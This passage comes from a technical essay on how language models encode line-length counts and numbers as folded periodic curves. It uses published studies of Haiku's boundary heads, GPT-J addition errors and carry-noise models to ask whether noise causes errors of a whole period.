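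Newline errors are the weaker half of the fourth step. If the line width is 120 and D is 75, misreading 37 as 112 would make the model break the line about 83 characters early, and misreading 112 as 37 would make it run past the margin. An ordinary miscount of a few characters moves the break by only a word, so the breaks to check are those that come dozens of characters early or late. Even some of these errors have nothing to do with counting. For example, the model may have expected a different next word. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple rule from the average vectors for characters remaining and next-word length, and tested it on real text. It scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they attribute the shortfall partly to wrong guesses about the next word.

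The fifth step is the most informative because it leaves little to adjust. If the model's own noise has standard deviation σ₀ and the experimenter adds σ₁, the total is √(σ₀² + σ₁²). For one neighbouring fold, the jump rate p should satisfy

Q⁻¹(p) = Δ / (2√(σ₀² + σ₁²)).

The first two steps measure Δ and σ₀, so the curve is fixed before the experiment begins. On the toy ring, where σ is originally 0.15, adding an equal amount of noise would raise the weak-noise error by 41% and the jump rate more than a hundredfold, to about one in 700. As a control, the same amount of noise in six random directions should have much less effect.

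The evidence for folds is a second cluster of errors, with few errors between it and the first. A sudden drop in newline accuracy would not be enough, because the decision to break a line has its own threshold. If the next word needs ten characters and nine remain, a one-character error reverses the decision, even if the count lies on a straight line.

Adding noise during training is a different test, because the model can then adapt its curve. Floor and Ramstad noted that optimised mappings bend less when the SNR is low. Similarly, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, found that small networks learning logical operations on pairs of angles had less curved internal representations when trained with noisier inputs. One could train small line-breaking models with different amounts of noise and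 check whether their count curves also straighten as the noise increases.

### Boundary heads and inserted symbols

The clearest fold in Haiku is in the output of one of its "boundary heads", Gurnee and colleagues' name for attention heads that compare the count with the line width. As the number of remaining characters changes, this head's output moves along a nearly straight line and then turns back, so it is similar when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. A later layer that received only this head's output could easily mistake 5 for 17, an error of 12 characters.

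Two other heads in the same layer prevent this. The first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20. The second's changes most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which 5 and 17 are far apart. The extra heads serve the same purpose as the second thermometer in the earlier example.

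Given this arrangement, a direct test would be to silence the second and third heads and look for errors of 12 characters. Gurnee and colleagues instead removed the whole two-dimensional space, which hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a newline. This shows that the model uses the space, but not what happens when only part of it fails.

Ringing also appears in the inner products that a boundary head computes. With the scale factor of 10 used earlier, the softmax suppresses it almost completely, but with a factor of 3, a similarity of 0.2 still gets about 1/11 of the weight of a similarity of 1. The softmax doesn't prevent jumps, because it never changes which inner product is largest. If noise has made the wrong one largest, that one gets the most weight.

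Inserted symbols can make Haiku misjudge a line's length without any added noise. Git, a program that tracks changes to source code, marks the start of a changed passage with the string @@, so in those files it makes sense to count from the @@ instead of the line break. Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the ordinary prose of their "aluminum" example while keeping the line length the same. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break then also attended to the @@, and Haiku failed to predict the newline, to which it had originally assigned a probability of 0.79.

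They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately, and it usually remained the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, mostly code symbols or separators such as >>, }} and ||. Strings that drew more attention away from the usual targets also tended to lower the probability more.

This looks more like a faulty input than a fold jump. Nothing suggests that noise pushed the vector across a midline, and a head that counts from the wrong starting point would produce a coherent but wrong count. A related test supports this reading. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model which of two pieces of text was shorter, the @@ caused errors too. But when the text after the @@ was by itself longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative, as one would expect if it measured length from the @@.

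One could test for a faulty input by moving the @@ along the line. If the input is faulty, the error should grow with the number of characters before the @@, whereas a fold jump would keep its fixed size. The result may not be clear-cut, because the heads divide their attention between the @@ and the line break. This blends the outputs for two starting points, and the blend lies off the curve because the curve is bent. Code symbols may also lead the model to predict code, where lines often end for other reasons. The link between attention and newline probability is evidence against that explanation, but it is only a correlation.

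### Errors of whole periods in arithmetic

Arithmetic offers more data on large errors, and models' codes for written numbers closely resemble the clock curves. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They described each number by one straight coordinate and four circular hands, which turn once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. The 10-unit and 100-unit hands alone, if equally long, form the running example, with x equal to the number divided by 100.

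For such a code, the theory predicts that noise should cause errors of 10 more often than errors of 1. If the four hands each have length 1 and we ignore the straight coordinate, adding 10 to a number moves the point only 0.62, because the hands with periods 2, 5 and 10 return to where they were and the slowest turns by 36 degrees. Adding 1 moves the point 2.40, nearly four times as far.

GPT-J makes this kind of mistake. It answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, and more than half of its wrong answers were numbers. Of these numerical errors, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected failures to carry, which would make answers 10 too low when the units digits add up to 10 or more. They rejected that explanation because such sums were no more common among these errors than among the others. They then found that the scores GPT-J gives to possible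 answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 above and below the right answer also score highly. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which explains why answers 10 too low are more common.

This is the strongest published case for something like a fold jump in a language model, but it lacks a measurement of the noise, and the distances are less favourable than in the simplified code. In GPT-J's first layer, the slower hands are generally longer, and the average distance between two numbers keeps growing as the difference between them increases to 99. A number's nearest neighbours in that layer may therefore not be the numbers that differ from it by 10. The relevant distances are between answers in the later layers, where the model turns its internal result into scores.

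The same study shows why a folded code might be worthwhile. In GPT-J, a straight line fits the vectors for 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers using their positions on this line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums under 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. If each position is typically off by about 1.6, the error in the sum is small enough to round to the right answer less than a fifth of the time. Sums computed from the line are never far off, but they are rarely exact. GPT-J's sums are usually exact, and its errors tend to be of 10.

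Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found the same contrast by training one model in two ways. GPT-2-XL had already learned periodic number codes from ordinary text, and after fine-tuning it reached 99.74% accuracy on sums. The same network trained only on sums from random weights developed no such code, reached 94.44%, and often missed by 1.

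They also removed parts of the code from the fine-tuned model. Without the slowly varying components in its feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, accuracy fell to 36% and the model made errors of 10, 50 and 100, though it usually still got the units digit right. Removing the fast components from the attention layers instead left accuracy at 78%, with errors smaller than 6. The running example would behave similarly without its slow hand. Because the experiment deletes components rather than adding noise, it shows what happens when the coarse information is missing, but not how much noise it would take to corrupt it.

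Errors of whole periods are common in other models as well. Zhou and colleagues found that multiples of 10 made up 93% of errors for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2, 87% for PaLM-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If all error sizes were equally likely, the share would be about 10%.

### What else could cause them

A separate code for each digit would produce many of the same errors as jumping folds. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) gave Llama 3 8B sums of seven numbers and found that most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors changed only one digit. They found a separate circle for each digit in the model's activations, and probes that read these circles recovered the whole number about nine times in ten. When they moved one digit to the opposite point on its circle, which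 should add 5 to that digit, the model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% expected from a random replacement. It came close in about half the cases.

On a circle for the tens digit, 3 and 4 are neighbours, so a small error on that circle changes the answer by 10, just as a fold jump does. The two can be the same event. In the running example, a jump is also an error of one step in the position of the slow hand. The size of the error therefore can't be used to distinguish a continuous folded curve from a digital code with one dial per digit. One would have to check whether the vectors between the digit positions form a continuous path and whether the later layers use it.

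A wrong carry is another possible cause, since it changes the next column by 1 and so changes the answer by 10, 100 or another power of ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested for wrong carries in GPT-J, but Levy and Geva's figures do not separate them from misread digits.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the errors larger models make when adding two long numbers without a calculator are carrying errors. The most common carrying error is to carry when a column adds up to 9, or not to carry when it adds up to 10. The other main type of error is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. Asked for 555555 + 123456, for example, it might begin to write the sum of 5555550 and 123456. Carrying errors and misalignment together explain 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.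 In misalignment, the fault is in the input to the addition, since the addition itself is coherent. The usual shift for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o is three digits, and Bie and colleagues attribute such preferences to the way each model splits numbers into tokens. Regularly spaced errors can therefore come from the format of the input rather than from a folded curve.

Some models' multiplication errors show a pattern with a period of 2. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found 3,542 wrong tens digits in the products computed by Qwen3.5-2B. Of these, 92.7% differed from the correct digit by an even number, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. A periodic code would produce this pattern if its period-2 component stayed accurate while the components with longer periods failed. However, the effect was weaker in two other Qwen models (about 68 to 70%) and absent in Llama-3.2-3B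 and Gemma 4 E2B, which were much less accurate. In the highest columns of the largest products, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by 1 instead. Bolton and colleagues examined only the answers, so the link between these errors and an internal periodic code is a hypothesis.

A periodic code can also arise for reasons other than protection against noise. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when models learn addition from scratch, how numbers are split into tokens determines whether such a code appears. If an answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a remainder after division by 1,000, and a circle suits remainders because they wrap around from 999 to 0.

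### The closest experiments to a direct test

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, tested a noise model of carrying that uses the same Q function as the jump formula. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers in 10,000 problems. For each column they calculated a "carry potential" from the columns to its right. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, for instance, the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the correct carry is the whole part, 1. Their model assumes that Gaussian noise disturbs the potential before the network rounds it down. If δ is the fractional part of the potential, the chance of a wrong carry is

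Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ).

Errors should therefore be common when the potential is near a whole number and rare when it is near a half. The error rates followed this pattern, and a curve with σ of about 0.05 explained 80% of their variation. At that noise level, a potential of 0.95 gives a wrong carry 16% of the time, and a potential of 0.9 gives one about 2% of the time.

They also pushed activation vectors from the average for one digit towards the average for the next. The output changed after a push of about 0.5 for vectors well inside a digit's region, but after only 0.1 to 0.3 for vectors near the boundary. In another check, they recalculated each digit from two probe readings, one for the column's own sum and one for the carry. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, whereas replacing the column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so most of the errors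 came from the carry reading. The same substitution would help with a folded count, because supplying the correct coarse position should remove fold jumps but leave the small errors.

In these errors, the wrong digit is next to the right one on a single path, so they are not fold jumps. Wen and colleagues also obtained σ by fitting the error rates, whereas the five-step test would measure it in the activations beforehand. Their model also fitted worse than a constant error rate when Bolton and colleagues applied it to multiplying two-digit numbers.

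Steering experiments have mostly moved a number coherently from one value to another. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes probes that read hands with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in a Llama model doing addition. Setting all of them to the positions for a chosen number also steered the model's answers on other tasks that involve cycles. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one count for another in Haiku, they likewise adjusted the preceding token to match. Both interventions imitate a faulty input, so they show that the model acts on a coherent wrong number, but not where between two folds its reading changes.

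None of the character-count studies described here added controlled noise to a count curve and looked for a threshold. A simpler first experiment, using arithmetic, would rotate only the period-100 component, shift the linear component to match, and leave the shorter-period components unchanged. If the model decodes by finding the nearest point on a folded curve, its answer should stay the same until the period-100 component has rotated about 18 degrees, and then change by 10.
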